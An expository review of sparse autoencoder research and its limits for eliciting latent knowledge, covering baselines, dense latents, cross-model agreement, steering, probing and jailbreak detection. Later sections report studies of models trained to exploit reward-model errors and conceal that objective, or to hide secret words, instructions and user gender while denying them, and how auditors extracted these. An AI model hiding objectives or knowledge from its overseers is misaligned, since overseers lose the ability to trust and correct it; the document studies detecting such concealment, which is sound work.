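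The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the best one or five latents detect a known concept, and guessing would give about 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers replace some of the latent values for one word with those for another, such as "Paris" with "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but keep its other answers about Paris the same. The score averages success at changing the intended answer and at preserving the others.

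| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On explanation scores, the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

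Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. They cite a probing score of 0.69 for the frozen decoder, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and an editing score of 0.73 for the soft-frozen decoder, against 0.72. Neither baseline reaches both scores. Across all models, layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of their 60 comparisons of single-latent probing or editing. Each comparison had only three runs per SAE, so the other 19 are poor evidence that the trained SAE and the baseline were equal.

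The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A soft-frozen latent can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature, roughly 30 times the 0.02 typical of unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The paper calculates a probability of less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ that an arbitrary feature lies within reach of the soft-frozen dictionary, but it defines "within reach" as a cosine of at least 0.8. A tighter limit of 0.95 leaves a learned component of at most 0.31. Under that limit, editing fell only to 0.68 and single-latent probing only to 0.64, and these results are harder to dismiss on the grounds that the baselines had learned.

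Explanation and probing scores depend only on when a latent fires, so they can't show whether the decoder directions are random. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline for these two metrics, and it does worse than the trained SAE on both. Its best single latents still achieve about three fifths of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept, just as some latents in the vault example matched the labels by chance.

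The editing score has a different weakness. On Llama-3-8B, one of the SAEs with a frozen decoder collapsed. It explained no variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. This is probably because an SAE that changes nothing gets nearly full marks for leaving other answers alone. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The close scores at these layers suggest that the metric is weak there and that even the trained latents were of little use for editing.

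At layer 12 the edits did work, but the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one. The test learns which latents to swap, so a group of latents can succeed if their directions add up to the right change, even if none of them is a variable of the model. The tie therefore shows that a good editing score doesn't prove that individual latents are variables of the model. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, and they say explicitly that their work is not a verdict against SAEs themselves.

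They also found that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training, it explained 86%. If SAEs get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions, it is less surprising that Paulo and Belrose found different latents from different seeds.

### Latents that fire too often

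SAE training is meant to produce latents that fire rarely, but some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. The activity of these dense latents is hard to explain from examples, and some researchers have treated them as defects and added penalties to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations.

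One study trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the first. It should have had as many if the training procedure produced them regardless of the data. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect, and the pattern held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

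This is good evidence that something in the activations causes the SAE to learn dense latents. It is weaker evidence about what that something is, because dense latents presumably account for much more of the variance than the same number of rare ones. A stricter control would remove a subspace that carries as much variance but that the dense latents don't span. The test also doesn't show that any single dense latent is a variable. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the right subspace along the wrong axes, since SAE training does little to favor one set of axes over another when latents are nearly always active together.

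One part of the pattern does come from the SAE. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner whose encoder and decoder directions were almost exactly opposite. Each pair reconstructs a single line through the activation space, with one latent for each side. Nelson and colleagues trace this redundancy to the rule that latent values can't be negative. The SAE splits the line into two latents, but the line itself may belong to the model.

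Sun and colleagues then investigated what the dense latents do. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text. At layer 25, about 20% promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. About 40% lie partly in a region of activation space that has almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing the direction of one of these changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the network's final normalisation step, so the model seems to use this direction to control its confidence. Token statistics alone can't explain this result, because it depends on what the trained network does with the direction afterwards.

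Another group of dense latents, in the middle layers, seems to change its meaning from text to text. In one passage, one latent of an opposite pair fired on facts about casinos and the other on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two fired on healthcare and a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other and had a second language model judge which latent's examples the output resembled. For this pair, the second model was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage and in 71% when they came from other passages.

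This resembles the counterexample from ARC's contest, in which a direction stood for a position on a list and the fact stored at that position could vary. An analyst who gave this latent a fixed label would be wrong about most texts. Sun and colleagues don't rule out that the latent instead has one constant meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise. They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

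### Agreement between trained models

If a latent reflects something that any good model would learn, an SAE trained on another model should find a counterpart. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) looked for such counterparts in pairs of models that divide text into the same tokens. Two models have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so the team could not compare the latents' directions directly. They instead compared when the latents fire, and then how their directions are arranged.

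First they ran the same text through both models and paired each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens did not overlap. They also required one-to-one matches. Usually about 20% of pairs remained.

They then compared the arrangement of the paired decoder directions in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the two sets, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the distances between all the directions within each dictionary to measure whether latents that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other. Neither measure changes if one space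 is rotated. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs at random and scored them again.

| Models | Layers | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 2 and 3 | 0.35 | |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | |

Shuffled pairs scored below 0.01 on both measures for the two Gemma comparisons. Middle layers matched best, and only the first layer consistently scored no better than shuffled pairs. The team also compared groups of latents for related words. Between a middle layer of Pythia-70M and one of Pythia-160M, 24 pairs of latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled. Between two Gemma models, 21 pairs for countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs.

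The gap between 0.70 and 0.20 for the Gemma-2 models suggests that a linear map can align the two arrangements but that the distances within them agree only weakly. The scores also depend heavily on the filtering. The Pythia score in the table was 0.03 before the team removed cases in which several latents shared one partner. Shuffling is also an easy baseline to beat, because any two models that place "rage" near "anger" and far from "Tuesday" will score higher when the pairs are correct.

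Lan and colleagues claim only a weak kind of universality, in which models have some similarly arranged groups of features, and they stress that SAEs don't capture these groups consistently. Two of their SAEs for Pythia-70M that differed only in random seed had an average SVCCA score of just 0.38 at matching layers. They trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, about 1% of what the public ones received. Low agreement between two models can therefore result from the SAEs, and Lan and colleagues caution against concluding that the models have no features in common where the dictionaries disagree.

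### One dictionary for two models

The matching step is unnecessary if a single dictionary serves both models from the start. A crosscoder, a design that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, reads the activations $\mathbf{x}_A$ and $\mathbf{x}_B$ of two models on the same text, computes one list of latent values, and reconstructs each model's activations with its own decoder:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W^{enc}_A\mathbf{x}_A + W^{enc}_B\mathbf{x}_B + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_A = W^{dec}_A\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_B = W^{dec}_B\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_B$$

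Every latent has one decoder direction in each model. The analyst counts a latent as shared if both directions have substantial length, and as specific to one model if its direction in the other has almost no length.

The loss favours sharing, though. The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's value by the combined length of its two directions, so one shared latent incurs the same penalty as two separate latents that always fire together, but takes up one place in the dictionary instead of two. Suppose model A represents whether the diamond is in the vault and model B represents whether a human would think so. These variables differ only when a theft is undetectable, so a crosscoder with too few latents would use one shared latent for both. The analyst might then report that both models represent the same variable, even though the two variables differ in the case that matters to ELK.

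Universal SAEs, from 2025, are stricter because they compute latent values from one model's activations alone and use them to reconstruct every model's activations. A latent must therefore be recoverable from each model separately, which resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents, with models in place of parts of the world. But a variable that all the models copied from the text would easily satisfy this requirement.

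### Agreement about the text or about the world

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that trained models will agree. They should also agree if latents copy the data, because the models being compared were trained on much the same data. The Pythia models, for example, were all trained on the same collection of text. The matching procedure makes these two explanations harder to distinguish, because it pairs latents by the tokens they fire on and keeps only pairs that share a top token. This favours latents for particular words, which untrained networks also produce.

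"Copying the data" could mean that the latents reflect the input tokens, which requires no training of the model, or that they reflect regularities of human writing that the model has learned, such as which words occur in similar sentences. The table shows which latents should have counterparts under each account.

| Networks compared | Latents reflect input tokens | Latents reflect learned regularities of text | Latents reflect the structure of the world |
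|---|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks on the same text | match | no match | no match |
| A trained and an untrained network on the same text | match | no match | no match |
| Two networks trained on similar text | match | match | match |
| Two networks trained on different kinds of data about the same things | no match | no match | match |

Lan and colleagues ran the second comparison in response to the work on random networks. They randomised Pythia-70M except for its embeddings, trained SAEs on it, and matched these with SAEs from the trained model. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and these had very low SVCCA and RSA scores. The researchers infer that their method detects structure the model has computed, not merely the sparsity of text.

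This is evidence against the first account, but it is weaker than it seems. SAEs that the team trained in the same way on ordinary networks kept only 2% to 4% of pairs, so the result should be compared with that figure rather than the usual 20%. The test also used Pythia-70M, the size at which Heap and colleagues found the random network easiest to tell from the trained one, so it would be more informative on a model with billions of parameters. Lan and colleagues didn't compare two random networks, which would have shown how much agreement the tokens and the filters produce without any learning.

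Only the last row separates regularities of text from structure in the world. The best-known evidence of this kind concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that different models converge on a common representation of reality. According to Lan and colleagues, that work found that vision and language models represent things more similarly as they grow and their training improves. Shared wording can't explain this convergence, because photographs and sentences are different kinds of data. But people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about. Similarity between whole representations also doesn't show that any particular latent in one model has a counterpart in the other.

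A sharper version would use data that nobody selected for human interest. One network could learn to predict readings from weather stations and another to predict satellite images of the same region. Researchers would train a separate SAE on each network and match latents by their activity on the same held-out days. They would repeat the matching with two untrained networks and with two networks trained on the same records in shuffled order. Shuffling keeps the individual readings and images but removes the way weather develops over time. If latents for an approaching storm front matched only between the networks trained on the true sequence, neither the raw inputs nor human habits of description could easily explain the match.

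## Tests of whether features carry the model's computation and hidden knowledge

A latent can have counterparts in several models even if none of those models uses it. Researchers test for use by changing a latent's value while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. They test for hidden knowledge by trying to read from the latents information that the model has but doesn't output. Both tests are closer to what ELK requires than measures of reconstruction or reproducibility.

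### Steering and ablation

Suppose latent i has the value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ on some input, and its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1. Setting the latent to a new value v changes the activation to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Ablation sets v to zero, which removes the latent's contribution. Steering usually sets v to a high value. In 2024, for example, Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge latent to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the question.

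An effect like this shows that later parts of the model respond to the direction, but not that the direction is one of the model's variables, because moving along any direction that overlaps with a variable also changes that variable. The merged latent from the vault example has direction $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ stands for the diamond's presence and $\mathbf{w}$ for a human's belief about it. Raising this latent by 2 raises both variables by about 1.41. The predicted footage then changes as an analyst would expect if the latent represented only the diamond. The analyst would discover the mistake only by checking a prediction that depends on belief alone, such as what the guard writes in his logbook.

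Steering a latent can change more than its label suggests. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal latents made a model harder to jailbreak (trick into answering requests it should refuse), but also lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs. The refusal directions may overlap with variables the model needs for ordinary tasks, or the steering may have pushed activations outside the range that later layers can handle. Adding random directions of the same length would help separate these explanations, because we would expect them to do as much damage only under the second.

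A null result is also hard to interpret. If an elephant latent has absorbed the animal direction, ablating the animal latent changes nothing on texts about elephants, even if the model relies on a variable for animals.

Interventions are most informative when the researcher can predict which outputs should change and how. That requires knowing what the model has to compute, which is rarely possible for a large language model.

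### A latent that tracks a count without affecting it

To get round this, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small language models on artificial languages with known rules. One language consists of arithmetic in prefix notation, where an operator comes before the expressions it applies to. To write it correctly, a model must know how many more expressions the string needs. This count c starts at 1, and each token changes it to

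$$c - 1 + a$$

where a is the number of expressions that the token takes, which is zero for a digit. After an operator that takes two expressions, the count is 2. One digit brings it down to 1, and another brings it to 0, which completes the string. The trained model wrote valid strings more than 99% of the time, so it almost certainly kept track of the count in some form.

The team trained SAEs on the output of the first of the model's two layers and found a latent that fired exactly when the count was 1. If the model used this latent to decide when to stop, holding it at a high value should have made the model finish after one more expression. The researchers tested four unfinished strings, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, while holding the latent at its highest value, at zero and at the negative of its highest value. The model still supplied the correct number of expressions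 every time.

In a second model, trained on a simplified form of English, one latent fired only on adjectives. Fixing its activation at various values had almost no effect on the mix of parts of speech in the output or on the share of grammatical sentences. Latents for other parts of speech gave similar results.

Menon and colleagues tested whether the SAEs had lost the relevant information by replacing the first layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and having the model generate strings. The table shows the percentage of strings that were valid, averaged over several dictionary sizes and sparsity settings. Without an SAE, every model scored above 99%.

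| Language | TopK | TopK, with inputs and reconstructions normalised | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched brackets | 49% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Prefix arithmetic | 99.9% | 0% | 33% |
| Simplified English | 92% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The loss ranges from almost none to total, depending on choices as minor as whether the analyst rescales the vectors. In the best case for arithmetic, the reconstruction preserved nearly everything the model needed, including the count. If the latent came from an SAE of this kind, the count was still in the SAE's output and reached the second layer without depending on that latent. Other latents may have carried it in a different form, or the second layer may have recomputed it from the operators.

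The latent therefore accurately described the model's state, but the model didn't need it. The models in this study are tiny, and the published arithmetic test covers only four strings, so we can't infer how often this happens in large models. Still, the result shows that a latent can track a necessary variable without being the one the model uses.

Menon and colleagues respond by adding a term to the SAE's loss that rewards latents for affecting the output, and they report that the resulting latents often have sensible effects. This makes the dictionary more useful for control, but it is weaker evidence about the model's own variables, because training with this loss can also produce a latent that mixes several variables and happens to be convenient for steering the output.

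### Detecting concepts that people can label

If a latent represents a concept, it should also work as a detector for that concept. The usual way to build a detector is to train a linear probe on the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared latents with linear probes on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they found the latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. They mostly used Gemma-2-9B and published SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents.

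A practitioner would normally try several methods and keep whichever did best on validation data. The team therefore simulated two practitioners, one who could choose among five standard classifiers and one who could also choose SAE probes. With ample, balanced data, the second chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and had a slightly lower average test score than the first. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain when labels were scarce or one class was rare, although the researchers had expected SAEs to help more in those cases. In a direct comparison on data with many wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than ordinary ones.

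An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. This raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when they also gave the ordinary probe a good way to use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

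Dictionary size had little effect on these scores, although it strongly affects which latents a dictionary contains. Newer SAE designs did only slightly better than older ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction loss may therefore be a poor guide to usefulness.

Losing to a linear probe doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. The probe can use any direction, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. Individual failures are more revealing. One latent distinguished English sentences that contained "living room" from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its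 label, "mentions of living rooms", looked correct on every English example. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

An automatic label can also be wrong from the start. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an analyst searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

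One result is more encouraging for ELK. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that fires on ungrammatical text. They tested it on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels. Measured against that vote, the latent was about as accurate overall as a linear probe trained on the original labels, but considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. An SAE is trained without labels, so training does not push its latents to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

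Part of this advantage is automatic, since any detector that fits the labels less closely also copies fewer of their errors. A detector that is 75% accurate overall and classifies half of the mislabelled quarter correctly can classify only 83% of the rest correctly. The latent must likewise have done worse than the probe on the correctly labelled sentences. Even so, its errors depended less on the labellers' errors, and a reporter for ELK would need the same independence.

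### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment that resembles the problem of the vault's owner, who labels ordinary cases and then needs an answer for a disguised one. They wanted to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even if a jailbreak disguised it. The training data contained four kinds of jailbreak, along with harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used different source datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless prompt that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms.

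A linear probe on the activations of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect on both the familiar and the new prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kinds but distinctly worse on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a basic concept. In that case, the SAE could be working as intended, while the probe combines many smaller concepts into the one the researchers wanted. The model's own concept may also fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks, since a jailbreak works when the model doesn't treat a harmful request as one it should refuse. If so, the latents should tend to miss the harmful prompts that the model answers and detect those it refuses. This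 would be worth checking, because latents that failed on the same prompts as the model would be good evidence about its ontology, even if they were poor detectors.

Another result makes this defence less likely to be a complete explanation. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which let it combine latents in any proportion. It still did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded some information about harmful intent, which a difference between human and model concepts wouldn't explain.

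The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that current SAEs are far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and that it is unclear whether such a set exists. They did not call SAEs useless, and had used the latents to quickly find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended with a bracket. The team corrected this before running the comparison, which may have favoured the linear probes, since they could otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets.

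### How reliably a latent fires

People usually label a latent by looking at texts that activate it. These texts can show that it fires only on one concept, but not whether it fires every time the concept appears. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably latents fire. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten new passages like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower the score.

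To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, the researchers showed human judges 62 that had failed to activate the latent. The judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the passages that defined the latent, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, most of the latents tested had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that were easiest to explain, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. An analyst couldn't have picked out these 82 latents from their labels or the examples behind them.

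Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Among smaller dictionaries, it also fell with size in all seven SAE designs that the team tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. This agrees with the finding that absorption is more common in larger dictionaries, although absorption may not be the only cause.

The averages probably overstate sensitivity in the largest dictionaries. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and those that often stopped firing when they shortened the passage. This removed 51% of the sampled latents at a dictionary size of 65,000 and 79% at a million. But passages that look alike to people may differ in ways that affect the model's processing, so some of the insensitive latents could be tracking a narrower variable than their labels suggest.

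If a latent for tampering had a sensitivity of 0.86, it would miss about one case in seven, even among cases that closely resembled those the analyst had used to label it. It could be less sensitive to new kinds of theft, just as the latent for living rooms was less sensitive in French.

### Secrets planted in models

All these tests start from a concept the researcher has chosen. In an auditing game, someone trains a model to have a secret, and an auditor tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters during training. The model also learned to conceal this objective. Smith and colleagues cite the study as an example of exploratory work where they still expect SAEs to be useful.

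In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues used a simpler secret, a single word. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, giving hints about a word without ever saying it. Each copy had its own word, which never appeared in its training data or prompts, so it had to infer the word from the hints it was learning to give.

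To find the word with an SAE, they searched a published dictionary of about 16,000 latents for those with the highest average activity while the model was giving hints. In the model whose word was "smile", latent 9936, which corresponds to that word, fired strongly on several tokens of a response that never mentioned smiling. They compared this method with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. The table shows how often each method succeeded. Each method had ten attempts per model, and some made five guesses per attempt.

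| Method | Models where at least one attempt succeeded | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2% |
| Making the model complete "My secret word is", before the game | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
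| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

With five guesses in each of ten attempts, the SAE could produce up to 50 different words. Picking 50 at random from the thousand nouns used as secrets would include the right one only 5% of the time, so the SAE clearly extracted some information about the secret. But it never beat the much simpler logit lens, and another model with no access to the internals did best. The researchers give that last result little weight because a model actively hiding an objective would be unlikely to give hints about it.

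Later in 2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, extended the work to three kinds of secret. The first was again a Taboo word. In the second, Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow an instruction hidden in the prompt in base64, such as "reply in Polish", without revealing the instruction. In the third, Gemma 2 9B learned to answer questions as if every user were female, or as if every user were male, while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from the conversation and whatever an extraction method had found.

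A dictionary has too many active latents to hand over unsorted, so the team ranked them. For a set S of selected tokens, latent i scored

$$\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\right)\log\frac{1}{p_i}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token t and $p_i$ is the share of all tokens on which the latent fires. The second factor favours rare latents. For the same average activity, one that fires on 0.01% of tokens scores four times as high as one that fires on 10%.

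On ordinary prompts, both the SAE and the logit lens significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model, which had no secret, did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. The base64 task was the exception, because the original Llama could already decode some of the instructions. This control is better than most in SAE research because it shows that the useful signal came from what the model had learned and not from the text or the dictionary alone.

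The comparison with other methods was less favourable for the SAE. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, starting the model's answer with "My secret is" succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. The SAE and the logit lens also helped in these two settings, but less. Nearly every method failed on the Taboo word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is often absent from the activations then. A dictionary can reveal only what the model represents on a given input, so an analyst also has to find inputs that make the model use the hidden knowledge.

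The training data also affected how well the internal methods worked. In an earlier draft of the second study, the Taboo and gender models trained only on material related to their secrets, which biased their activations towards the secrets all the time and made the internal methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo word. The final version added ten times as much unrelated conversation to prevent this. The 20 models in the first study trained only on conversations from the game, so the success rates for the SAE and the logit lens in the table may be inflated in the same way.

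### Known and unknown concepts

Supporters of SAEs can reply that most of these comparisons test the wrong skill. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Acting on a known concept means detecting, producing or removing a concept the researcher has supplied. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept itself, for instance by asking what makes people click on a headline without having a candidate in mind.

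The best-known negative results do involve known concepts. Besides the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, the paper describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that covered 500 concepts. Four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting the concepts in text, and both prompting and fine-tuning beat them at making a model mention a concept. These results are unsurprising because labelled examples let a probe find the best direction for detecting a concept, and chat models are trained specifically to follow instructions. For the same reason, the results are poor evidence about ontology, since even a perfect list of a model's variables might work less well than a prompt for making the model mention a concept.

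Peng, Movva and colleagues give two main examples for unknown concepts. In the first, researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represented whole texts, such as news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, and turned their descriptions into hypotheses. These hypotheses yielded more statistically significant findings than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. But this method uses the model as a tool to find patterns in headlines. It would work just as well if the latents described the data and the model never used them.

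The second example concerns the model's own computation. In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, they found active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". This suggested that it had chosen the rhyme in advance and not when it reached the last word, and intervention experiments supported this. (The method was a close relative of the SAE.)

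This is better evidence about a model's variables than a high detection score, because the researchers hadn't chosen the concept beforehand, its timing showed that it wasn't simply a response to the current word, and the interventions tested a specific prediction about what the model would write. It doesn't establish that "rabbit" is one indivisible variable in the model, but the conclusion that the model plans its rhymes doesn't require that.

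The position paper also explains why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can test the idea directly, for example by labelling the headlines by hand, and no longer needs the latent. On this view, a dictionary's latents don't have to be complete, reproducible or correctly labelled, as long as enough of them lead to ideas that pass an independent check.

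It is less clear how much discovery depends on SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed from an SAE latent for punctuation that the machine-written texts in one of their datasets tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found that an ordinary probe, run over a large sample of text, led to the same discovery. In the auditing games, where the auditor also didn't know the secrets, the SAE helped but did not beat the logit lens or the best prompts. That may be because the secrets were only partly unknown, since the auditor knew what kind to look for. A single-word secret also suits the logit lens, which outputs a list of tokens. An SAE might do relatively better on a hidden objective that takes a sentence to describe.

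### The distance from eliciting latent knowledge

In ELK, no independent check is available. A researcher can test a hypothesis about headlines by reading headlines, but nobody can look behind the thief's screen. The position paper's argument therefore helps more with discovering that the model represents something about the diamond than with trusting what the latent indicates when no one can confirm it. Interventions can partly replace the missing check, because they compare the latent with the model's predictions and don't require knowing the truth about the vault.

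In the studies of planted secrets, the researchers could check their results because they knew the secrets, but this knowledge also made the search easier. In the first study, they read the activations at layer 32 because they had found that the secret word often appeared there, and in the second they tuned their methods on validation data with known secrets. The secrets were ideas that people already have words for, and the published dictionary contained a latent for "smile" before anyone trained a model to hide the word. Each model also learned its secret in a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues caution that secrets that develop more naturally may be represented in a more distributed way and so be harder to extract.

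The largest difference is that these experiments had nothing like the human simulator that could easily be mistaken for the secret. A model whose secret word is "moon" doesn't also have a variable for another word that people wrongly believe is the secret, so an auditor who finds a strongly active latent for "moon" is unlikely to misread it. The experiment on harmful intent came closer, since the detector had to generalize from familiar prompts to ones that disguised the intent in new ways, but people could still label the new prompts correctly.

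A closer imitation would be to train a model on records in which some observers are occasionally fooled, so that good predictions require both what happened and what the observers believed. An analyst would label the latents using only cases in which nobody was fooled. A separate team that knew the truth would then score the labeled latents on the remaining cases, which would reveal any latent that merged the two variables.

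## The dispute over whether sparsity is the right guess about a model's ontology

Researchers who accept these experimental results can still disagree about what to do next. An SAE's designer guesses in advance that a model's variables are directions and that only a few are active at once. One camp thinks this guess is close enough to the truth that researchers can improve it step by step. Another thinks researchers must first learn what form the variables take. Some doubt that a network has a fixed list of variables.

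### How much a wrong guess reveals

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis helps explain why he doubts the SAE designer's guess. If the world favours certain concepts, a designer has to discover their form and can't choose it. Similarly, someone who maps New York without looking at it will get the streets wrong, and adjusting the map won't help until they look.

Decision trees are a precedent from machine learning. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple questions, which makes it easy to read. In principle, a large enough tree can represent almost any rule, but in practice, people who wanted accuracy combined many trees into a random forest, which is hard to read for much the same reasons as a neural network.

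Sparsity has better support than decision trees did, because most things are absent from most situations. But a designer can't infer from this whether to penalise total activity or limit the number of active latents, or whether activations are the right thing to make sparse.

How much a wrong guess matters depends on whether its results help researchers find a better one. Suppose the right method requires 20 correct yes/no design choices. If the results are unintelligible unless all 20 are correct, a researcher will have to try about half of the roughly one million combinations on average. If each correct choice makes the results a little clearer, the researcher can change one choice at a time and find the right method in about 20 trials.

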